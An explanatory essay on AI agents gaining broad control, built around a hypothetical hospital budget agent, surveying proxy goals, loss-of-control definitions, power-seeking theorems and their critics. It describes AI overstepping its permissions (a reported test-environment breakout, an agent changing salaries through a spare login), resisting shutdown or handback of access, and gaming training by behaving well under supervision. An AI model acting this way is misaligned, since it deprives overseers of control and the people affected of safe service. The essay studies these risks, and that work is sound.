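# AI systems that gain broad control: why their mistakes could be more serious, and how to prepare

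## What control by an AI system means and where the concern comes from

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction at each step. Agents already write and run software, browse the web and move money, and companies and governments keep giving them more to do. A long-standing concern in AI safety is that the more such a system controls, the more harm a flaw in its goal or judgement does, and the harder that harm is to undo. This concern applies both to systems that make ordinary mistakes while holding a lot of power with everyone's approval and to systems that get hold of things nobody gave them.

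A hypothetical group of six hospitals brings in an AI agent to allocate its yearly budget. In the first year the agent only advises. It reads the accounts, waiting lists and admission records, and each month it proposes how to split the money between departments. The finance director can accept, alter or ignore the proposal. The proposals are good and checking them takes up her time, so in the second year the board lets the agent move money and pay bills itself, up to a monthly ceiling. In the third year it also sets the rotas, decides which vacant posts to fill, and signs and ends contracts with suppliers. The board reasons that most of a hospital's money goes on staff and supplies, so an agent that controls neither can't make most of the possible savings.

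The board told the agent to lower the cost per treated patient without letting waiting times grow. This is a proxy goal, the measurable goal a system pursues, which leaves out part of what people care about. The board wants people in the region to get good care, next winter as well as this one. Cost per treated patient reflects this fairly well in an ordinary month. But standby nurses, extra saline and a contract with a second supplier all cost money in such a month and treat nobody, so an agent that works only towards the measured goal will sooner or later cut them. Then a bad flu season comes and the hospitals run short. The shortage is an unintended outcome, a result that the people who set the goal did not want or foresee.

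The same gap between measure and purpose occurs in real systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it goal misspecification and describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people grading them but no more accurate.

The flaw in the hospital agent's goal is there from the first day, but the agent's power to act on it grows. In the first year, the agent can only propose the cut, and the finance director may reject it. By the third year, the agent has made the cut, the nurses have found other jobs, and the second supplier has sold its capacity to someone else. Control here means the ability to decide what happens to money, computers, information, machines or people's work, regardless of job titles. If the finance director approves every proposal unread, the agent already controls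 the budget in its first year. Control becomes expansive when it covers many resources or processes, beyond what the task needs. The agent's control in the third year may qualify, because it can then end contracts, a power it doesn't need to allocate a budget.

"Control" can also mean people's control over the AI system. Bengio and colleagues define this as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. An agent can run most of a hospital group while the board keeps full control of the agent. Much of the argument about AI and control is about how long such an arrangement lasts, and how much the board's control helps if nobody notices when it is needed.

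### Granted control and taken control

The board gave the hospital agent everything it has. This undramatic route to broad control is probably the more common one, since each step has a decent business case. Bengio and colleagues expect economic incentives, strategic pressure and the hope of an early lead to shape how organisations deploy AI, and to push them to drop safeguards such as limited permissions where those take time or money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, also describes a slower version in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence without any single decision to hand it over. At the other extreme, people may release highly autonomous agents on purpose. The agenda cites the projects Conway and Moltbook as evidence that existing agents can act with a high degree of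 autonomy, even earning money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running.

The other route is for the system to take control. A guide to loss of control from the research organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates permissions from affordances. A permission is an action or kind of access that someone has authorised. An affordance is anything the system is able to do in its surroundings, authorised or not. Suppose the hospital's IT department gives the agent a login so that it can read salaries, and the same login happens to allow changes to them. The agent has permission to read salaries, but changing them is only an affordance. If it lowers next month's overtime rates because that lowers the cost per patient, it has taken control that nobody gave it. *Loss of control*, an overview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports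 a real case of this kind, in which OpenAI models under internal evaluation in 2026 broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The routes aren't always clearly distinct. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions and affordances. In a much milder hypothetical case, the hospital agent's monthly report accurately lists the savings the agent could have made with power over purchasing. After a year of such reports, the board consents to give it that power, persuaded mostly by the agent's own output.

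The difference between control an AI system is given and control it takes still matters for preparation. An organization that grants control leaves a record in meeting minutes, contracts and access lists, and can usually withdraw that control. People will notice control the system has taken only if someone is comparing what it does with what it was allowed to do.

### Capability, control and intent

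An AI system can be very capable, in control, or hostile without being either of the other two. People who discuss these risks often treat a very capable system as if it would be in control, and a system in control as if it would be hostile.

A capability is a task a system can perform and how well it performs it, which is separate from how much the system controls. By 1960, learning programs could beat their own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play, but they controlled only a checkerboard. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of an AI that wrongly flagged benefits applicants in the Netherlands for fraud. Flagging forms takes no remarkable capability, but the flags caused harm because of what they were connected to.

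Intent is the property that causes the most trouble, partly because people routinely attribute it to machines in everyday speech. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the example of a driver who says the car didn't want to start, and warns against reading human motives into artificial systems in the same way. His orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it can have. If that is right, greater capability doesn't automatically make a system wiser, kinder or malicious. According to 80,000 Hours, the argument requires only that the system behave as though it is pursuing an objective, not that it have goals in a deep psychological sense. Such a system represents an outcome, plans for it and adapts when it meets an obstacle, as a self-driving car does with its destination.

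The concern doesn't depend on AI systems being malicious. The hospital agent that cuts the standby nurses isn't trying to harm patients. Even with a good goal, it could do damage if, for example, a software fault made it read 1,200 beds as 120. Stix and colleagues call such failures pure malfunctions, and think they might still occur occasionally even if researchers found a way to give AI systems exactly the goals people intend.

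A system's tendencies still matter. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental incidents, which stop once someone breaks the connections that drive them, from adversarial ones, in which the system adapts and works against the response. An agent that resists correction is a much worse problem than one that is merely wrong. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the extreme scenarios: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them in ways that undermine human control, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The argument that mistakes grow more serious as control expands requires only that a system have a flaw and enough control to act on it.

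### From Wiener to the statute book

The worry about machines taking control is older than computers. Gruetzemacher traces it to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which the computing pioneer Alan Turing later cited, although the machines in the novel never take over. The first statement that resembles the present argument came from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*, responded to the popular reassurance that people can always step in and change what machines do because people make them.

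Wiener replied that people may be able to understand any machine eventually, but the machine can finish its task long before they do, too late for the understanding to be useful. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles but can't stand up because he gets no signal from them about the position of his body. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch but no timely information doesn't know when to press it. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which makes so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His military example was a machine that learns from war games and then wins on points at the cost of national survival, because the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted.

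From these cases he drew a warning that people still quote. If we use a machine that we cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The warning is about the combination of a flawed purpose and a machine that people cannot stop in time, since either alone is tolerable. In its first year, the hospital agent has a flawed purpose, but a finance director can catch the result. By the third year, it has the same purpose and acts on it hundreds of times between board meetings.

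The bottle factory makes too many bottles, but it doesn't try to acquire a second factory. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, gave a reason to expect that more advanced systems might. Omohundro argued that an AI system with harmless goals could still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom restated the idea four years later as the instrumental convergence thesis: many different final goals give a system reason to seek the same means. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people with very different aims all find reasons to file a tax return, though nobody has a drive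 to do it. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to general readers.

For another decade, mostly researchers and philosophers discussed this concern, but it then quickly entered official documents. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. This became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition has a section on loss of control. Stix and colleagues record that in 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 included loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI must identify, respond to and report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed it as a systemic risk that companies have to assess and mitigate. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal included loss of control in a federal bill the same year.

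### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system has come to operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They report that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

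Gruetzemacher adopts this fairly narrow definition because it keeps emergency planning focused on catastrophes. Even so, "loss of control" can cover different events. Bengio and colleagues restrict their section to active loss of control, in which the system undermines oversight, and treat over-reliance on AI as a separate, passive kind. Gruetzemacher counts long over-dependence as accidental loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both ceding control passively and having it actively undermined. Other writers narrow the term further by applying it only to systems more intelligent than humans.

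The wider definitions don't require recovery to be nearly impossible. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists a series of departures, any one of which is enough to meet its definition, including operating beyond the intended scope and pursuing unintended goals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses graded levels, with ineffective corrective measures and large-scale harm at level 5, and expects loss of control to emerge gradually. Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Their examples include courts that can't do their work because they are swamped with AI-generated fake evidence.

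The hospital example makes the differences clearer. Suppose that in the third year, the flu season exposes the shortage of nurses and saline. The board switches the agent off in an afternoon, but rebuilding the reserves takes ten months.

| Definition | Is it loss of control? |
| --- | --- |
| Bengio and colleagues | No. The board regained control in an afternoon. |
| Stix and colleagues, who grade events by severity and persistence | Only a "deviation", their lowest degree. "Bounded" loss of control means great damage that is difficult to contain, and "strict" means permanent and maximal harm, such as extinction. |
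| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Arguably yes, since the agent pursued something other than what the board intended. |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes for the hospital group, which could not reliably achieve its own goal. Not necessarily for the health ministry above it. |

Stix and colleagues worry that using "loss of control" loosely will lead to false alarms and then to disbelief, which is a good reason to keep the definition narrow. But the narrow definition is about how hard it is to regain control over a system. The hospital spent ten months repairing what its system did while it was still under control, so a board that planned only for loss of control in the narrow sense would have no plan for the saline.

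## Judging whether a system would seek more control than it needs

The board gave the hospital agent all the control it has. It is harder to judge whether such an agent would also seek control that nobody offered, and a board has to form a view before it can find out. The standard reason to expect this behavior is instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that different goals often call for the same means. Since 2016, researchers have proved several versions of the thesis as theorems, and philosophers have replied that the theorems prove much less than readers tend to think.

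Informally, the argument goes like this:

1. The system has a final goal and chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve that goal.
2. Some things help with almost any goal. A system that is still running, still has the same goal and has more money or computing power can usually do more towards it.
3. So the system has a reason to secure those things, even if nobody mentioned them when setting the goal.
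4. Unless something outweighs that reason, the system acts on it.
5. Some of those actions cost people resources, or their ability to correct the system.

Hardly anyone disputes step 2, but the argument runs into problems at step 4. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have but not rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the wealth is worth to him and would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

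Step 5 also leaves open how far the system would go. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

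Thorstad is criticizing an argument about human extinction or something equally final, so he asks for proof of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The hospital board doesn't need that proof to be concerned, because an agent that quietly takes over payroll is a serious problem for six hospitals, even if it would never try to take over anything else.

### An agent that is indifferent to part of its world

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the world as a set of regions. At each step, an agent allocates resources among the regions and picks an action in each, which may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent maximizes the sum of separate utilities for each region's final state. It is indifferent to a region if that region contributes the same utility whatever happens there.

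"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it produces more resources than it uses, like solar panels that eventually return more energy than it took to make them. Suppose an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere. If that plan gives the agent more utility than it could get from the rest of the world without drawing on the region, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

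This holds even if the agent cares slightly about the region. If events there can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, it still takes the resources whenever the plan elsewhere is worth more than u + Δ.

In one toy world, each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently scrambles it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. Its utility is the number of 1s, with each region weighted by importance. If one region has a weight of zero, the agent burns all of that region's bits, or all but one, as long as the other regions start with enough 0s to be worth flipping.

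If the agent stopped with two unburned bits in the worthless region and a 0 somewhere that counts, it wouldn't have acted optimally, because it could have burned one of those bits and used the energy to turn the 0 into a 1. Giving the region a positive weight doesn't protect it either, because the agent then sets as many of the region's bits as it can to 1 and burns nearly everything else.

For the hospital agent, next winter's readiness is a region with weight zero, and the spare saline is just something to turn into savings.

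In the model, a powerful system would take people's resources unless doing so would use up more resources than it gained. This would be true even if resources were more plentiful elsewhere, for example in space, because an agent that can mine the asteroids can also take what is here. The system would trade with people only for as long as trade brought in more than force. These results weaken two common reassurances, that such a system would leave people alone because it could find more resources elsewhere and that it would find trade more worthwhile.

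Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already accepts the informal argument. The agent in their model always finds the best strategy, which no real system does, and it is not part of the world it acts on.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects instead that we already knew an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. The weights in the toy world come from outside, presumably from the designers, and if the human region has a large weight, the same mathematics implies that the agent will move resources into it. Designers could also make the agent averse to risk, cap its utility, or forbid certain actions.

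This seems right, within limits. The theorems show what follows if an agent is indifferent, but not how common indifference is. That is a large gap in a general argument about all advanced AI. The gap is smaller for an agent that people have told to minimize a single number, because such an agent is indifferent to whatever the number leaves out.

### Counting reward functions

The best-known theorems are meant to hold without any assumption about what the goal is. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The world is a finite set of states, the system's actions move it between them, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. A discount rate γ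 between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose the board asks the hospital agent to hand back its access. If it complies, it is switched off. If it keeps its access, it can go on to reach any of three other outcomes: the cheapest supplier, the fullest stores or the shortest waiting lists. Suppose also that each of these four final outcomes gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and that nothing else matters. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so three times in four the agent must keep its access to reach the best outcome. This is because keeping access leaves more outcomes available, even though nothing in the example makes the agent value access for its own sake.

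Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

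In the hospital example, being switched off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random draw. Having kept access, with three outcomes one step away, has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (That this equals the three-in-four chance above is a quirk of rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two numbers measure different things.)

By counting rearrangements of rewards, Turner and colleagues partly answer the objection that real goals aren't random draws. They prove that when one choice offers a copy of everything another offers, plus more, most reward functions favour the first choice or neither. "Most reward functions" here means most rearrangements of a set of rewards, whichever numbers one starts with. For example, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, say 0, 1, 2 and 10, to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the 10 can be reached only by keeping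 access.

Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

The theorems have limits that matter for the hospital:

- They concern optimal policies in finite worlds. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalize, but they hadn't proved it.
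- Patience matters. If γ is 0, the agent looks only at the next state, and keeping access has no advantage over handing it back.
- Keeping options open can be harmless. By the same reasoning, a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, since that rules out every future in which the vase is whole.
- The step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at other people's expense is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

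### From optimal policies to trained systems

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It requires only that the decision-making procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its goal settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If many changes would redirect it towards the larger set of outcomes and few would redirect it back, most settings lead it to the larger set. This covers a range of procedures, including some that learn from experience and make many mistakes.

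Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine which settings a real training process would produce in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider all the goals that perfectly fit an agent's behaviour in training, which they call the training-compatible goal set. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" fit the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

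Suppose a trained agent faces a new situation where it can accept shutdown or carry on. If it has learned a goal that makes shutdown the better choice, that goal must give shutdown a higher reward than any state the agent could keep returning to, because rewards from repeated visits add up. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states produces a goal that favours carrying on. This new goal fits the training just as well, because neither state came up in training. If there are n such states, every goal that accepts shutdown has n counterparts that avoid it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training avoid shutdown. That is three quarters with three such states and 99 percent with 99.

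Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions, and their theorem depends heavily on two of them. The first is that the agent's goal is picked at random from the compatible set, whereas real training may heavily favour some compatible goals over others. The second is that the new situation is so different that the agent can't get from it back to any state it saw in training. A hospital agent that trained on ordinary months and then faces a flu season can expect ordinary months again in spring, so the theorem as proved doesn't cover it.

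*The Veto Variable* (2026) fairly describes the result as replacing one idealization, the perfect agent, with another. It also notes that Turner himself has since argued that trained systems don't generally optimize the reward they received in training. If he is right, we can infer little about a trained system from even a flawless theorem about reward functions until we know what the system has learned to pursue.

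*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could itself strengthen the wrong goals. A system with a broad unwanted goal, and enough understanding of its situation, would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize anything else. This behaviour would earn high reward, which would reinforce the goal that produced it. Once the system detected that training was over, it would seek power more directly. Unlike the theorems, which only give proportions of goals, this argument proposes a mechanism. But it assumes that the system already has such a goal and can tell training from deployment, and neither assumption follows from the theorems.

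### Thorstad's and Gallow's objections

Thorstad's 2026 paper makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. He calls the first "premise shifting". The argument for catastrophe needs agents that set out to disempower people, but the theorem is about agents that avoid being switched off. Avoiding shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already doing something terrible, but not why the system would do it. POWER in the technical sense is only a good position from which to pursue one's goals, and an agent could want that position for a benign goal, such as saving the whales. Turner and colleagues largely concede this in the limits they state. The hospital board would still have reason to worry about an agent that won't hand back its access, even if the agent didn't set out to disempower people.

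In his more ingenious objection, about "threat durability", he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave, filled with harmless activities such as counting sheep. By the same counting, entering Dreamland is now optimal under most reward functions. In the hospital example, if handing back access leads to ten kinds of sheep-counting while keeping it still leads to three outcomes, handing it back leads to the best outcome ten times in thirteen.

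A defender of the theorem can accept this, but then the danger is easy to fix. Or the defender can say that a sensible agent would see that all ten are much the same and value them alike. The second reply is surely better, but it assumes something about what the agent values, and the counting was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

The third objection, which Thorstad calls "motivational inertness", is that an agent isn't motivated by the ways its values could be rearranged. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he was close to doing so. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates far more rearrangements under which he would commit a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

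The most important objection is that a count of goals becomes a probability only if the goals are roughly equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar assume this for simplicity and say they would like future work to investigate how likely it is to hold. Thorstad thinks that a capable system trained in a reasonable environment will extend its values sensibly, as most people do. No theorem settles the question, because the answer depends on how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations.

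In his 2024 paper, he also objects that the models assume what he calls a wise fool, an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. He adds that the theorems ignore designers' judgement and leave out moral understanding and motivation.

Thorstad also rejects the informal argument that misaligned systems will seek catastrophic power because they are misaligned. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. He accepts that systems sometimes learn the wrong thing. An agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head, and another learned to collect keys when its job was to open chests. But he thinks such cases depend on the systems being very simple.

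When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right reasons. This is evidence that such a model can recognize the problem, but only weak evidence of how a model acts when it has tools and a goal to pursue. The experiments and incidents of 2026 are better evidence of that.

Gallow offers a different criticism. He grants that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires and reasons perfectly, and that her desires are drawn at random from all possible ones. A desire here is a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. He then asks whether, when Sia chooses among n options, perfect rationality makes her pick some kinds of option with a probability greater than 1/n.

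"Instrumental Divergence" by J. Dmitri Gallow examines which options Sia, a hypothetical superintelligent AI with randomly selected desires, would tend to choose. For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each, so predicting her choice depends on how probable those desires are. Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance, keep her present desires intact, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources.

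Gallow denies that the bias towards later choices is a taste for power in any ordinary sense, though it sounds like one. According to Thorstad, he also argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The biases can also conflict. A critic of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, described a case where one bias favoured an option and another counted against it, and Gallow replied that he had no idea which would outweigh the other. He added that the thing to dispute was how he spread probabilities over desires, and asked what distribution his critics preferred.

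The hospital agent's goal, cost per treated patient, ignores nearly everything, whereas a randomly drawn desire puts some value on everything, down to the position of each chair in each ward. This makes the hospital agent much closer to the one Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe, which strips resources from whatever its utility function leaves out. So Gallow's result is less reassuring about systems that pursue one measured number than about a mind with random desires. But the worry about such systems then depends on what people know about their goals, not on the idea that almost any goal would lead a system to seek more control than it needs.

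*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis, but that it often fails to predict what an agent will do because the agent's options can't be ranked by power. For example, control over rotas and control over purchasing each allow things the other doesn't, so neither gives strictly more power. The thesis predicts better when an agent has a chance at absolute or near-absolute power, which would include almost everything its other options allow.

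Even then, the strength of the motive matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because states at least modestly value the welfare of people in other countries.

### Three meanings of power

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "power". Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, separate three meanings.

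Resource control power is the ability to direct things that matter to people, including other people's work. The president of the United States has a great deal of it. This is the kind of power that would let a system do serious harm, and it is what "control" means in the hospital example.

Goal-robust power means being able to achieve a particular goal however events turn out. A traveller with taxi money has more of it than one without, because she can still reach her destination if the bus breaks down. A chess player gains it by controlling the centre of the board, long before she can see how she will win.

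Goal-agnostic power means being well placed to achieve a wide range of goals, as judged by someone who doesn't know which goal the agent has. Turner and colleagues define one such measure, which they call POWER. It helps an observer make predictions, but the agent has no use for options that serve only goals it doesn't have.

Levinstein and Rushing think that a capable agent with a distant goal will generally seek robustness. Whether this leads it to seize resources depends on the goal and on what the agent can already do. Most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would turn down the presidency because the job would get in the way of what they want. Similarly, a system built to calculate the digits of π might seek to own chip factories, but it might do better in a healthy economy that keeps inventing better chips without its help. Levinstein and Rushing end up agnostic about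 whether an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, and their personal estimate of the probability is 25 percent.

The hospital agent could make its savings robust by signing a second saline supplier, as the board would want, or by making its own contracts impossible for the board to cancel. Both count as goal robust power, but only the second takes control away from anyone. A board will therefore learn more by asking whose ability to make decisions the agent's plans would take away than by asking whether the agent "seeks power".

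### Carlsmith's prerequisites as a checklist

The philosopher Carlsmith offers a more practical approach in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He lists the conditions an AI system must meet before the usual story about power-seeking applies to it. He calls this behaviour "going rogue", meaning that the system tries to gain or keep power in problematic ways that people did not intend.

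The agency prerequisites are that the system makes plans, acts on them, sticks to them, and considers rogue plans among its options. The motivation prerequisites are that it aims at outcomes in the world, and does so over a period long enough to acquire power and use it. A system that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to benefit from stolen computing power.

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because a good artificial employee would meet them. He is much less sure about the incentive prerequisites, and thinks people too often skip them. It isn't enough that power would be of some use. Going rogue has to beat the best alternative overall, and he breaks that comparison into parts. Satisfaction is how good things are for the system if it behaves. Ambition is how much it values what it would gain. Inhibition is how much it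 disprefers what it would have to do along the way, and failure aversion is how much it disprefers trying and failing. If p is the system's estimate of its chance of success, going rogue is worthwhile roughly when

p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking the payment system, with even odds of getting away with it and a life on the run if she does. The hospital agent has a similar opportunity because its payroll login happens to let it change salaries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent values control over pay at 60, but breaking a rule it learned in training reduces that to 40. It values getting caught at -40 and carrying on as normal at 10. At even odds, going rogue has an expected value of 0, so the agent behaves. If its chance of success rises above 62.5 percent, it goes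 rogue, even though its motives haven't changed.

Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments about superintelligence assume a system that can take over the world very easily and by many routes. The risk of failure then hardly affects its choice, and if it is reluctant to use one route it can find another, so even a little ambition is enough for it to seek control. Without that assumption, one has to look at the details of the system's motives and options. The same reasoning applies on a small scale wherever nobody is checking. For example, an agent could easily take over a payroll system that no one audits, so it would need little ambition to do so.

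For the hospital agent in its third year, the checklist looks like this:

| Prerequisite | Hospital agent |
| --- | --- |
| Plans, and acts on its plans | Yes. The board put it in charge of budgets, rotas and contracts so that it would. |
| Sticks to a plan over time | Probably, if it carries its notes and targets over from month to month. |
| Considers taking control nobody offered | Unknown. The payroll login makes such a plan possible, and records of its planning may show whether it has come up. |
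| Aims at outcomes in the world | Yes, at a lower cost per treated patient. |
| Long enough time horizon | Yes for payroll, since lower overtime rates would pay off within the budget year. |
| Satisfaction | Possibly low. No cost is ever low enough, so there is always more to gain. |
| Ambition | Considerable, because most of a hospital's money goes on staff and supplies. |
| Inhibition | Unknown, and it depends on training. It can't be averse to all use of power, since its job includes negotiating contracts. |
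| Chance of success | High, unless someone compares changes in pay with what the agent has permission to do. |
| Failure aversion | Low if the worst that happens is that the IT department reverses the change. |

The board can change several of the other rows, even though it can't fill in the "unknown" ones from theory. If it removes the spare payroll access and has someone review every change in pay, the chance of success falls whatever the agent's motives are.

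None of this would have stopped the agent from cutting the standby nurses, because it had permission to cut them and didn't have to seek any control. A board that got a reassuring answer in every row could still have run short of nurses in the flu season.

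## Estimating how much worse a mistake becomes as control grows

The damage the hospital agent's flawed goal could do depended on how much the agent controlled. A simple model roughly estimates this relationship. In some cases harm grows much faster than control, and in others it doesn't grow at all.

### What a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world, called attributes, and a machine that works for that person. The person's utility, a number for how good things are overall, rises whenever any attribute rises, but a shared limit on resources prevents all of them from rising together. The machine receives a proxy utility function that includes only some of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step to maximize that proxy.

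They prove in their first theorem that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. As long as anything is left to take from those attributes, taking it would raise the score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same argument about a region that an agent is indifferent to.

This may be harmless if the minimum is comfortable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is very harmful:

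- Pushing the world too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Utility then eventually falls below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough to bring it there. This happens whichever incomplete proxy the person chose and whatever method the machine uses. The first condition holds, for instance, when attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and each has returns that diminish towards zero.

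Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy. Utility rises at first, because there is plenty of diversity and well-being to spare, but then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

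The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was mostly favourable but included a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The concern is fair, since no organization has a written utility function to check against the paper's conditions. The model is more useful for identifying which features of a situation make an incomplete goal harmful.

### Four hospital services

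Suppose the hospital group has a budget of 100 units, with 25 each for surgery, outpatient clinics, standby staff and emergency stores. Welfare is the sum of the square roots of the four budgets, so each extra unit does less good than the one before. It starts at 4 × √25 = 20. The agent's goal counts only surgery and clinics. If the agent may move a share f of the other two budgets, it moves all of that share and splits it evenly, which gives

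welfare = 10 × (√(1 + f) + √(1 − f))

| Share of the omitted budgets the agent may move | The agent's own score | Welfare | Fall in welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 20% | 11.0 | 19.9 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 12.2 | 19.3 | 3.4% |
| 100% | 14.1 | 14.1 | 29% |

Doubling the agent's reach from 50% to 100% makes the loss more than eight times as large. When the reach f is small, the loss is roughly f²/8, so doubling f multiplies the loss by four. As f increases, the loss grows faster than this, because the last units the agent takes from a service are the ones that service needs most. Meanwhile, the score the board sees improves in every row.

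The loss stops at 29% because a budget can't go below zero. A loss close to the unlimited one in the second theorem would require an omitted attribute that could get far worse than an empty storeroom.

These results also depend heavily on the square roots, which are an assumption about how the services add up to welfare. Other assumptions give very different losses:

| How the services add up | 20% moved | 50% moved | 100% moved |
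| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of square roots | 0.5% | 3.4% | 29% |
| Plain sum, every unit equally valuable | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain sum, omitted services worth twice as much per unit | 6.7% | 17% | 33% |
| Services multiply each other's value (geometric mean) | 2.0% | 13% | 100% |
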